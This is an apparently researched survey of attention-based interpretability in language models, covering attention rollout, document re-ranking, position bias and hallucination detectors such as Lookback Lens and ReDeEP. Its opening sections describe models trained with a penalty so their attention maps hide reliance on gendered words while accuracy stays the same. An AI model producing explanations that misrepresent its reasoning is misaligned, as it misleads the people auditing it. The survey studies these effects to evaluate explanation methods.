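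One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender was a strong clue. A BiLSTM got 96.4% right with about 50% of its attention on gendered words such as "she" and "Mr". With the penalty, its accuracy was the same, but less than 0.1% of its attention was on those words. When the words were removed from the data, accuracy was 93.3%. Three people looked at highlighted biographies and judged that gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's. They rated the manipulated model's highlights almost as trustworthy as the original's, at 2.67 against 3.00 out of 4.

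The method also worked on BERT, a transformer that reads its whole input at once and doesn't generate text. Pruthi and colleagues attached an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia to each film review and penalised attention to the review. BERT's average attention to the review fell from 59% to below 0.01%, but its accuracy stayed near 91%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The recurrent models avoided the penalty by moving information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. A BiLSTM trained to identify gender was still over 99% accurate when the team set its attention weights on gendered words to zero. In the same test, the accuracy of a model without recurrence fell to about 50%, because it could not move information between words in this way. Its vectors for gendered words had instead grown longer during training, so that a tiny weight multiplied a large vector.

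The result doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces deceptive weights, because the models had to be trained with the penalty to produce them. It matters most when someone offers an attention map as evidence about a model they trained themselves.

### The length of the vector

A transformer multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, so a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.05 contributes a vector of length 0.045, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. A map of the weights would show the first token as nine times as important, although its contribution is less than a quarter as large.

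*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured how much each token contributes to a head's output. It wrote the output as a sum of terms αⱼ f(xⱼ), where αⱼ is the attention weight on token j and f(xⱼ) is the token's value vector after the head's final linear step, and used the length of each term as the token's contribution. Earlier studies of BERT had found very high weights on the marker that separates two passages. The marker's vectors were short, and they tended to be shortest where the weights were highest (the rank correlation was −0.69). The heads were in effect placing weight where it would change the output little, much as many generators do with the first token of a prompt.

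For ordinary words, the correlation between attention weight and vector length was close to zero (−0.06). But common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, and the weights didn't reflect this. A document's share of attention is therefore most likely to mislead when much of it falls on punctuation, separators and common words.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested both measures on a task with known answers, using attention in a German-to-English translation model to match each English word to its German counterpart. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so the choice of layer mattered far more than using lengths instead of weights.

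A long vector doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the model's output either. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and later layers may ignore the direction a vector points in.

### More than one set of weights

Jain and Wallace's alternative weights gave almost the same output. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that a transformer head can have alternative weights that give exactly the same output. When a text has more tokens (n) than each value vector has numbers (d), some combinations of the value vectors add up to zero, and adding the coefficients of such a combination to the weights leaves the output the same. Because the weights must also sum to 1, there are at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change them without changing the output.

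Each value vector in a BERT attention head has 64 numbers, and 128 is a typical size in larger models. With 128 numbers and a prompt of 2,000 tokens, there are at least 1,871 independent ways to change a head's attention weights without changing its output. Many of these changes would move weight from one document to another, so the head's output doesn't determine each document's share of the weight. The weights can change less when they are strongly peaked, because weights near zero can't go much lower.

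Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output, and call what remains "effective attention". In BERT, this removes the peak on the separator. But some effective weights can be negative, so they can't be read as shares of a whole. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention is mistaken, and construct a version of effective attention that is still a probability distribution. Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection also applies here. The model computes one particular set of weights from its queries and keys, and the proof shows only that nobody could recover that set from the head's output.

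### Mixing across layers

A transformer's layers also mix information between words, as the BiLSTM does before attention. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of the vector at each position in BERT still came from the word at that position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, some other word contributed the most at 30% of positions.

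Two of their findings make this less serious for documents than for words. A simple linear map could still identify the original word from its last-layer vector 93% of the time. And most of the information mixed in from other words came from nearby ones, which in a long prompt will usually belong to the same document. An attention map may therefore point to the right document even when it points to the wrong word. This is an extrapolation to long prompts, since their texts had at most 92 tokens.

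Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the mixing back to the input with a method called attention rollout. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to its input, so a position always keeps some of its own content. Rollout represents this by averaging the attention matrix W of each layer with the identity matrix I, and then multiplies the layers together:

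A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

rollout = A(last layer) × … × A(first layer)

Suppose a token in document 2 gives 0.6 of its first-layer attention to document 1 and 0.4 to itself. Averaging with the identity matrix changes these weights to 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose also that the answer position attends only to itself in the first layer, then gives 0.8 of its second-layer attention to the document 2 token and 0.2 to itself, which averaging changes to 0.4 and 0.6. Rollout then assigns 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to document 1 and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to document 2. Document 1 gets 30% of the weight assigned to the two documents, although the answer position never attended to it.

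Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effect on the prediction with the weights. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger model that classified film reviews, they compared the weights with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout with no established method except raw attention.

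In a generator, each token can attend only to earlier ones, so when rollout multiplies attention across layers, it shifts weight towards the start of the prompt. Abnar and Zuidema warn that the result needs correcting for this. Without a correction, the first document would gain weight simply from being first. Rollout also ignores the value vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which still uses the method, cautions that it doesn't track the exact hidden states.

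### Weight on a document that counts against the answer

An attention weight is never negative, so it can't distinguish a word that raised the probability of the output from one that lowered it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this makes an explanation wrong. Their test removes the feature with the largest weight and checks whether the model's confidence in its original prediction rises. If it does, the feature was working against the prediction, and the explanation fails the test.

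Raw attention failed on 31% of restaurant and business reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut these rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Failures were more common in models with more layers.

The same thing could easily happen with retrieved documents that disagree. A model that answers "Berlin" may attend most to the passage about Bonn, and removing that passage may make "Berlin" more likely. The output depends on the passage about Bonn, but citing that passage as the source of the answer would be wrong.

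### From classifiers to retrieved documents

Some of the 2019 objections don't apply to transformer generators. A BiLSTM can move information between words without attention, which is how Pruthi and colleagues' model kept its accuracy with the attention weights on key words at zero. In a transformer generator, attention is the only route from a document to the position where the model writes the answer. If every later position in every head gave a document no weight, its content couldn't affect the answer.

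That holds only when all the routes are considered together. If the question comes after the documents in a prompt, information from the documents can move to the question's tokens in early layers, and then from those tokens to the answer position. A map of the answer position's own attention weights would miss this indirect route.

Shuffling the weights is also likely to affect a generator more than a classifier. The classifiers often did nearly as well with equal weights, because clues to the class appeared throughout the text and the output was a single number. A model that has to copy one date from one of five documents can't weight every token equally. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that even in Jain and Wallace's experiments, shuffling had much more effect on questions about news stories than on classification.

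The problem of redundancy does carry over to retrieved documents, because they often repeat each other. Mixing and the possibility of training a model to produce misleading attention weights also carry over. Pruthi and colleagues trained a recurrent English-to-German translation model, which generates text, to produce such weights. They cut the attention on the correct source words from 20.6% to 7.0%, and the quality score fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. The problems of vector length, uniqueness and sign come from the attention formula itself, so they apply to any transformer.

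*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that theory has not settled the dispute and that both sides rely mainly on experiments. The early experiments can't settle it for models that generate text, because they used other models and tasks.

### Tests on recent language models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head and layer of small generators with up to 3 billion parameters. This raised the attention on those tokens by 16% to 24% in the models for which they report figures. Predictions didn't improve overall, and one model may have got worse.

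Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but doesn't control it. Their experiment is a fairly weak test of that claim, because the average weight on the tested tokens rose only from about 0.011 to 0.013 or 0.014, and they confirmed the increase only over short distances. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of moving weight from one document to another.

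Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested a setting much closer to retrieval. They built questions for which the model's answer reveals its source. For example, a model may know that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, while the prompt contains one passage that places the club in Ankara and another that places it in Calgary. If the model answers "Calgary", it must have used the second passage, and a good explanation should rank the words of that passage above those of the first. Sun and colleagues ran such tests on five language models and four datasets, with one or two passages per prompt.

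Attention did poorly in most settings, and it favoured the earlier of two passages regardless of which one the model had used. Every method tested became less accurate as the passages got longer. Integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, and masking one word at a time were both biased towards the later passage. This weakens part of Jain and Wallace's 2019 case, which compared attention with gradients and the deletion of single words. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that combining gradients with attention generally works better than attention alone. The bias found here conflicts somewhat with that report, though integrated gradients don't use the attention weights.

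Sun and colleagues kept only passages that contradict the model's memory, because otherwise they couldn't tell from the answer whether it came from memory or the passage. Their results therefore can't show whether attention would reveal that a model answered "Berlin" from memory when the document contains the same answer.

The most accurate method in their tests still used attention, taking the weights from heads that earlier research had linked to the use of context. It beat the ordinary attention map in every setting, although it too favoured earlier passages. The poor results for attention maps may therefore be due in large part to how people combine the heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues address this by learning how much each head should count.

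## Ranking documents by the attention they receive

Attention weights can be useful for sorting documents even if they explain individual answers badly. A ranking only requires that relevant documents usually receive more weight than irrelevant ones. A ranking is also easier to check than an explanation, because people can label which documents are relevant to a question but not what a model used. Researchers have ranked documents by attention since 2020, first to train retrievers and later to reorder search results directly.

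### Fusion-in-Decoder

Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, introduced Fusion-in-Decoder, a compromise between one long prompt and K separate runs. The encoder processes each passage with its title and the question, but without the other passages. The decoder then generates one answer while attending to the encoded tokens of all the passages together. This is cross-attention, meaning that the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder.

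Encoding the passages separately saves a lot of computation. When all the passages are in a single prompt, every token attends to all the earlier ones, so computation grows with the square of the number of passages. In Fusion-in-Decoder it grows in proportion to the number of passages, which let Izacard and Grave use 100 per question. Their larger model, with 770 million parameters, got 51.4% of Natural Questions right, compared with 44.5% for Lewis and colleagues' system. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the scores were 67.6% and 56.1%. Going from 10 passages to 100 added 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA.

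The design also makes the attention weights easier to interpret. Each document's vectors contain only that document and the question, so weight on them can't reflect another document's content, as it can when all the documents share a single prompt. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) points out that the encoder ignores a passage's place in the list, so shuffling the list doesn't change the prediction.

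### Training a retriever on the reader's attention

Later in 2020, Izacard and Grave used this cross-attention to train the retriever, so people didn't have to label which passages answer which questions. This method, known as attention distillation, assumes that the more the decoder attends to a passage while writing the answer, the more relevant that passage is, as *Scaling Down, LiTting Up* (2023) summarizes it. Each passage's score was its cross-attention averaged over all its tokens and all the decoder's layers and heads.

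A softmax turns these scores into a distribution a(d) over the documents. The retriever has a distribution of its own, r(d), which is the softmax of its retrieval scores divided by a temperature. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure that is zero when they are identical:

loss = Σ a(d) · ln [a(d) / r(d)]

The step that reduces this loss fastest changes each document's retrieval score in proportion to

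a(d) − r(d)

In the original RAG model, the corresponding quantity was the posterior minus the prior, so attention has replaced the posterior. When the generator (often called the reader in this work) ignores its documents, the posterior gives the retriever no training signal, as in the collapse described earlier. Attention still provides a signal in that case, but it may be unrelated to the documents' relevance.

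Li, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling the Magic*, found a failure that fits this description. They used Contriever as the retriever and Falcon-1b, a small model that received five documents in one prompt, as the reader. For each document, they multiplied the attention weight on each token by the length of the token's value vector, then summed the results. In one experiment, they trained the retriever and reader together from the start. In another, they first fine-tuned the reader on question answering, then trained the retriever on the reader's attention. The hit rate below is how often the top five documents contained an answer.

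| Training | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: hit rate | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together from the start | 27.2% | 3.0% | 30.6% | 2.2% |
| Reader only | 31.8% | 39.1% | 44.6% | 51.6% |
| Reader, then retriever | 35.2% | 64.5% | 54.6% | 64.3% |

With a fine-tuned reader, distillation raised the hit rate on Natural Questions from 39.1% to 64.5%. With an untuned reader, it made the retriever far worse than the Contriever it started from. That system (first row) still answered 27.2% of the questions correctly, although its documents almost never contained an answer. Most of those answers must have come from parametric memory, so the attention had little to do with their source.

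Li and colleagues also looked for a way to recognise a good reader before using it to train a retriever. In 1,000 examples from each setting, they selected the 5% of document tokens whose embeddings were closest to the answer. On Natural Questions, the average attention score of these tokens was 0.039 in the original Falcon-1b, 0.052 after fine-tuning, 0.066 after the successful distillation and 0.017 after the failed run.

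The failure itself may have caused that last figure, because the ruined retriever rarely supplied a document containing the answer. The rise from 0.039 to 0.052 is better evidence, since it came before any change to the retriever. But the sign is specific to this method, as the same pattern did not appear when Li and colleagues trained a retriever on perplexity (how well the reader predicts the answer) instead of attention.

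### Ranking with a single prompt

*Scaling Down, LiTting Up* dropped the retriever training and ranked passages directly by Fusion-in-Decoder's cross-attention. Chen, Jimenez Gutierrez and Su (2025), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, did the same with general-purpose language models. Their method puts the candidate documents in one prompt, with the question at the end, and generates no text. A document token t gets the score

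s(t) = (1/|Q|) · Σ α(k→t)

where the sum runs over all layers, all heads and all tokens k of the question, |Q| is the number of question tokens, and α(k→t) is the attention from k to t.

These raw scores are biased towards long documents and punctuation. Chen and colleagues therefore run the prompt a second time with "N/A" in place of the question and subtract the second set of scores from the first. They discard tokens whose result is more than two standard deviations below the document's mean and add up the rest. The total measures how much extra attention a document gets because of the question. A refinement of the method uses only the query-focused retrieval heads mentioned earlier, which were chosen because they did well on labelled examples.

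Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *ReAttn*, correct for two remaining faults. One is that attention is drawn to words that also occur in the question. If someone asks who produced a film by a certain director, every document that names the director gets extra attention, even if it is about something else. ReAttn therefore multiplies the score of each token that also appears in the question by

w(t) = ln[(N + 1) / (df(t) + 1)] / ln(N + 1)

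where N is the number of candidate documents and df(t) is the number that contain the token. With 200 candidates, a word found in all of them gets a weight of 0, and a word found in only one gets 0.87.

The other fault is that a few tokens can receive most of a document's attention. ReAttn computes the normalised entropy E of the attention across the tokens within each document, which is separate from the entropy over documents. It then multiplies each document's score by 1 + E − Ē, where Ē is the average of E across the documents, weighted by their scores. Suppose document A has a score of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.4, and document B has a score of 0.45 and an entropy of 0.7. Ē is then 0.54, so A's score falls to 0.43 and B's rises to 0.52, which ranks B above A.

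Tian and colleagues tested this by reordering the top 200 results from BM25, a standard keyword search, on eleven collections. The scores below are nDCG@10, a measure out of 100 that is highest when the ten most relevant documents come first, in order of relevance. "Written ranking" means prompting the same model to write out the order of the documents, a few at a time.

| Model | Written ranking | All heads | All heads + ReAttn | Selected heads | Selected heads + ReAttn |
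|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | 46.5 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.3 | 48.5 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 43.6 | 43.0 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 45.3 |

BM25 alone scored 38.4. (These are plain averages over the eleven collections. A few of the averages printed in *ReAttn* don't match its own scores, such as 49.3 where the scores average 48.9.)

The smallest model barely improved on keyword search when it had to write out a ranking, but ranking the documents by its attention worked much better. ReAttn itself adds only 0.4 to 1.1 points, though it improved the score in all 66 combinations of model, method and collection.

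ReAttn's entropy correction lowers the score of a document whose attention falls on a few tokens, even though a passage that answers the question in one short phrase might also draw concentrated attention. The correction still helped on average. With the 3B model and all heads, it added 0.3 points by itself, as much as the correction for shared words did.

### Position in the prompt

The order of the passages doesn't affect Fusion-in-Decoder, but it does affect a model that reads them all in a single prompt. *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on attention by giving Vicuna-7b 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and averaging the attention to each document over its tokens and over all layers and heads. Documents near the beginning and end got more attention than those in the middle. This U-shaped pattern remained when the researchers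 shuffled the documents, so it didn't come from their content.

Relevance mattered too. The tenth document got noticeably more attention when it was the one with the answer. Hsieh and colleagues proposed that the two effects simply add up:

attention(d, k) = relevance(d) + bias(k) + noise

where k is the position of document d. They tested this on 100 questions. If one document gets more attention at position 1 than at position 10, other documents should too, and this was true of 83% of the pairs they compared. If one document gets more attention than another at position 1, it should also do so at position 10, which held for 72%. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. Adding the effects also implies that the gap between two documents stays the same wherever they both stand. The gaps at different positions had a rank correlation of 0.76, so the formula is a fair approximation.

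Researchers removed the position effect by putting the same dummy document at each position in turn and subtracting the attention it received from that of the real document there. Suppose document 1 receives an attention of 8 and the dummy receives 7 in the same position, while document 10 receives 4 and the dummy receives 2. Document 1 ranks higher before the subtraction, but document 10 ranks higher afterwards, by 2 to 1.

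The next table shows how often the document containing the answer ranked in the top three when it was in the middle of the prompt.

| Ranking method | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Raw attention | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Asking the model whether each document is relevant | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the question given the document | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Calibrated attention | 0.74 | 0.68 |

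Raw attention ranked documents only slightly better than a random order when the right document was in the middle, the hardest position for it. An ordinary attention map has the same weakness whenever the right document is there. After calibration, the same weights gave the best ranking of all, so they already contained information about relevance that the position effect had hidden.

Hsieh and colleagues then redistributed attention among the documents during generation according to the calibrated scores, keeping the total on the documents the same. With two models and two datasets, accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points when the answer was in the middle, and it improved in 22 of 24 settings. Unlike Dangal and Shakya's experiment with function words, this one shows that moving attention between documents can change the answers, at least when the shift is large. However, the procedure needs an extra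 run for each position, and Hsieh and colleagues caution that preferring certain positions may help in some tasks.

In *Attention Instruction*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2024) illustrate the bias with a prompt of three documents. The second document received less attention than the others, wherever the answer was. This matches the U-shaped curve, but it is a single example that they chose to display, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

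Their main experiments were larger, with 2,655 questions and five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They added two sentences to the prompt that told the model which document contained the answer and instructed it to rely mainly on that document. When these sentences gave the right document's number, accuracy rose in every model, by 4 to 10 points in Llama-2-chat. When they gave a wrong number, Llama-2-chat's accuracy fell by as much as 25 points. Describing the document's position in words, such as "midsection", had little effect.

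Zhang and colleagues also measured the attention in one of these models, Mistral, on ten examples. Naming a document in the prompt increased the attention on it whether or not it contained the answer. A high weight may therefore reflect that instruction as much as the document's content. The experiment doesn't prove that attention caused the changes in accuracy, because the instruction could have affected the answer in other ways.

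It is unclear how far the position effects carry over to newer models. *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026), a study that tries to reproduce them, describes earlier findings as inconsistent across models, datasets and methods of evaluation. Sun and colleagues, for instance, found that attention favoured the earlier of two passages, which isn't quite a U-shape. Anyone applying a correction measured on Vicuna in 2024 to another model should therefore measure the bias again first.

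### Attention sinks and document length

An attention sink is a token that absorbs attention without contributing much content, as the first token of a prompt often does. *AttnComp* measured the attention on the first token from 16 heads in one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using four sets of documents: search results 1 to 20, 41 to 60, and 81 to 100, and 20 random Wikipedia passages. The first token got more attention as the documents became less relevant, but the amount changed little among the three sets of search results. This measure therefore seems more useful for detecting a complete failure of retrieval than for telling good results from mediocre ones.

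A document's share of attention only compares it with the other retrieved documents, so the top-ranked document may still be irrelevant. Even among five random passages, the top one has a share of at least 0.2.

Length also distorts a ranking, and the direction depends on whether the method adds up a document's weights or averages them. Hsieh and colleagues average the weights. Chen and colleagues add them, which favors long documents, and rely on the "N/A" run to remove this advantage, since a long document also gets more attention when there is no real question.

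Hsieh and colleagues calibrate by replacing the document while keeping the question and the position fixed, which isolates the effect of position. Chen and colleagues leave the documents in place and replace the question. Subtracting the attention measured in this single extra run removes some of the effects of position, length and punctuation, but it removes a bias completely only if the bias is equally large in both runs. If a real question doubles the attention on every token, a document with twice as many tokens as another still gains twice as much attention.

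Jin and colleagues studied how aggregation, document quality, position and token type affect attention weights. They then used the weights to rank retrieved documents, decide where to place each one in the prompt, and filter out those that aren't useful. Their method needs no training and did better than the baselines they compared it with.

Each of these uses requires something different from the weights. Ranking requires only the right order. Placement can use the position bias by putting the best documents where the model attends most. Filtering requires a score that is low for every document when none is relevant, which a share can't provide.

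### Relevance and reliance

Tests of ranking methods compare the rankings with human labels of whether a document is relevant to a question. These labels don't show how a particular model reached its answer. The methods of Chen and colleagues and of Tian and colleagues compute scores from the question's tokens, before the model has written any answer. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can rank the right document first and then answer without using it.

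In some of Tian and colleagues' results, a model's attention could locate the evidence in a long prompt, but the model often failed to use it to answer correctly. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, Llama-3.1-8B answered 46.5% correctly with the whole history in its prompt. A ranking based on selected attention heads of the same model put 85.5% of the relevant material in the top five passages. When the model received only those five passages, its accuracy rose to 59.8%.

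On a second benchmark, CLIPPER, using five passages instead of three raised the share of relevant material from 93.8% to 96.9%, but accuracy fell from 47.6% to 41.9%.

Correcting the attention weights to improve the ranking may make them a worse guide to which document the model used. Hsieh and colleagues looked at 712 questions that Vicuna got wrong when the document with the right answer was in the middle. For each question, they took the document worded most like the response as a sign of which one the model had used. In 74% of cases, that document was in the half that received the most raw attention, compared with 50% expected by chance. The model's responses depended heavily on the first document, whether or not it was relevant. Calibration subtracts this preference for certain positions, so it would often rank the document with the right answer first, even though the model had based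 its wrong answer on another document.

Similar wording is itself weak evidence that the model used a document, because all the documents are about the same subject as the question. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) makes this objection to similarity measures in general, and argues that only an intervention can isolate real use. Its own test, like ContextCite's, measures how much less likely the original response becomes after a deletion. The remaining documents keep their original labels. Otherwise, deleting document 2 would renumber document 3 as document 2, and a response that cites "document 3" would become less likely even if the model had not used the deleted text.

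## Detecting unsupported text from attention to the context: the Lookback Lens

Ranking documents by attention doesn't show when a model attends little to any of them and writes something they don't support. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tried to detect unsupported text from how the model divides its attention between the prompt and the text it has already written. They studied what they call contextual hallucination, in which the prompt contains the correct facts but the model still gets them wrong. Their detector uses only the attention weights and doesn't compare the model's text with the prompt.

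### The lookback ratio

At each step, every head has a mean attention weight on the tokens of the prompt, A(context), and a mean weight on the tokens generated so far, A(new). The lookback ratio is

A(context) / [A(context) + A(new)]

The lookback ratio is 0.5 when the average prompt token gets as much weight as the average generated token. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the model has written 20, and an attention head places 0.60 of its weight on the prompt and 0.40 on the model's own text. The mean weights per token are 0.0006 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.02), or about 0.03, even though most of the weight is on the prompt. If the head divides its weight the same way after the model has written 200 tokens, the ratio rises to 0.23. A change in the ratio during a long answer may therefore reflect only the answer's length.

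The lookback ratio doesn't show which document the model attended to, or whether it attended to any document. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) point out in *AggTruth* that the "context" in this ratio is the whole prompt, including the system's instructions and the question. Weight on the first token, a common attention sink, also counts as attention to the context.

### A classifier over all the heads

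In Llama-2-7b, each token has 1,024 lookback ratios, one per head. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a span of text, which gives a vector v, and pass it to a logistic regression:

P(supported) = σ(w·v + b)

The vector w has one coefficient per head, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. In an invented case with two heads, the coefficients are 4 and −3, and b = 0. Ratios of 0.8 and 0.3 give σ(2.3), or 0.91. If the second head's ratio rises to 0.9, the probability falls to σ(0.5), or 0.62, although the model is attending more to the prompt.

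The training data for the Lookback Lens came from the chat version of Llama-2-7b, which summarized 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 Natural Questions items from supplied documents. GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, marked the unsupported spans. It judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct, and people who checked 70 of the summaries agreed with it 97% of the time.

The main test was whether a classifier trained on one task works on the other. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For "marked spans", the boundaries of the supported and unsupported text were known in advance. For "windows", the classifier scored every run of eight tokens, and a run counted as unsupported if any part of it was.

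| Detector | Marked spans: questions to summaries | Marked spans: summaries to questions | Windows: questions to summaries | Windows: summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Hidden vectors, layer 28 | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Separate entailment model | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.618 |

(An entailment model reads two texts and judges whether one follows from the other.)

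The window results are the realistic ones, because a detector in use isn't given the start and end of each unsupported statement. An AUROC of 0.66 means that, given one supported and one unsupported window, the detector ranks them correctly about two times in three. On new examples of the training task, the detector using hidden vectors scored higher than the one using lookback ratios, about 0.96 against 0.86. It seems to have learned more patterns specific to that task, which didn't carry over to other tasks.

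### Choosing text with the classifier

Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to guide the model as it writes. The model generates eight alternative continuations of eight tokens each, the classifier scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats. The classifier can't choose between single tokens because the model computes its attention before it picks the next token, so all the candidates share the same attention weights.

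The Lookback Lens classifier was trained on the news summaries and tested on XSum, another set of news articles. Using it raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. An entailment model trained on about 731,000 examples performed similarly, at 59.0%, while classifiers based on hidden vectors gave no improvement. On Natural Questions, the Lookback Lens raised accuracy from 71.2% to 74.2%.

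The procedure selects among texts that the model has already written and doesn't change the model's attention, so these gains don't show that attending more to the prompt makes a summary more accurate. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the XSum summaries, so the classifier may have learned some of GPT-4o's own tendencies. The method can't help when all eight candidates are wrong, and generating eight takes extra computation.

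### Heads with negative coefficients

Many heads had negative coefficients in the trained classifier, so more attention to the context did not always indicate better support. Chuang and colleagues retrained the classifier on selected heads to see how much the positive and negative heads each contributed.

| Heads used | Questions to summaries | Summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 0.853 | 0.820 |
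| 100 with the largest coefficients of either sign | 0.828 | 0.811 |
| 100 most positive | 0.754 | 0.744 |
| 100 most negative | 0.744 | 0.730 |

The negative heads were nearly as informative as the positive ones, but a mixture of the two was better than either group alone. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the positive heads tie the output to the context, while the negative heads keep it consistent with what the model has already written. They didn't test this explanation, but the result counts against averaging all the heads into one map, because an average treats every head's attention to the context as a sign that the text is supported.

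However, a negative coefficient is weaker evidence about a single head than it looks. It describes how the classifier's prediction changes when that head's ratio rises while the other 1,023 stay fixed. Matys and colleagues found that heads are strongly correlated with each other, so a head can get a negative coefficient just by correcting for the others. When they examined heads one at a time, attention to the passage was usually higher for supported text, and for some datasets this was true of almost every head. More attention to the passage therefore goes with more support on average over many texts, but not reliably for a particular head or sentence.

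### Copied text and stored knowledge

Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward network, which processes the vector at each position separately. Researchers have linked these networks to facts the model learned in training. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) argue that a detector should measure both parts. A model may write something unsupported because it took too little from the documents, or because what it learned in training overrode them.

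Their external context score uses attention only to select tokens. For each head, it takes the 10% of context tokens with the highest weights, averages their final-layer vectors, and measures how similar the average is to the vector of the generated token. A head that attends strongly to an irrelevant passage should therefore score low. The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the prediction. It converts the model's running vector into a distribution over next tokens before and after the network acts, and takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two. The detector combines them:

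hallucination score = α · Σ (parametric scores) − β · Σ (context scores)

The sums cover selected networks in later layers and selected "copying heads", which tend to make the tokens they attend to more likely in the output. The constants α and β are positive.

In Llama-2-7b, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average context score for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. On RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people marked the unsupported parts, the detector's AUROC was 0.746 with Llama-2-7b, 0.824 with the 13B version and 0.752 with Llama-3-8B. The best competing methods reached 0.729, 0.809 and 0.709. This modest lead is uncertain, because Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, later reported about 0.85 for two of the competing methods on the 13B model.

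Sun, Zang and colleagues also replaced the attention weights of 32 copying heads with random ones and, in a separate test, multiplied the output of five feed-forward networks by ten. Both changes reduced the likelihood of truthful responses more than the same changes to neighbouring heads and networks did. This is good evidence that truthful responses depend on these components, but it doesn't show that the same components cause hallucinations when the model is unaltered.

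In another experiment, Sun, Zang and colleagues found the part of the document that received the most attention during each hallucinated response, and asked GPT-4o whether that part was enough to reveal the error. It was in 77.5% of cases, so an attention map would usually have highlighted the right passage next to a wrong statement. They conclude that the model more often loses the information after attending to it than fails to attend to it. The percentage is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as how often a randomly chosen part of the document would have passed the same test.

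Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object in *LUMINA* that these scores predict hallucination but had not been shown to measure use of the documents. The scores also require a choice of heads and layers for each model and dataset. *LUMINA* instead measures context use by replacing the retrieved documents with random ones and recording how far the next-token distribution moves. Checks on four models found that this measure was higher with documents than without, and higher for summaries than for answers to questions. Any good measure of use should pass both checks, though a poor one might too. Comparing outputs under different documents is closer to a test of reliance than anything computed from a single run.

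### Finding the words a model is about to use

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, asked which context tokens a model uses. Their method, DAGCD, divides each context token's attention weight by the total weight on the context. This is the document attention share from earlier, computed for single tokens. Unlike the lookback ratio, it shows where in the context the weight falls.

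The test used questions that the model answered wrongly without the context and correctly with it. Context tokens belonging to the correct answer counted as used, and all the others as unused. A logistic regression on the attention shares from all heads distinguished used from unused tokens with 97.4% to 98.0% accuracy in six Llama-2 and Mistral models. Since few tokens in a passage belong to the answer, a classifier that labeled every token unused could also be highly accurate. The AUROC, which was at least 0.988, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how common each class is.

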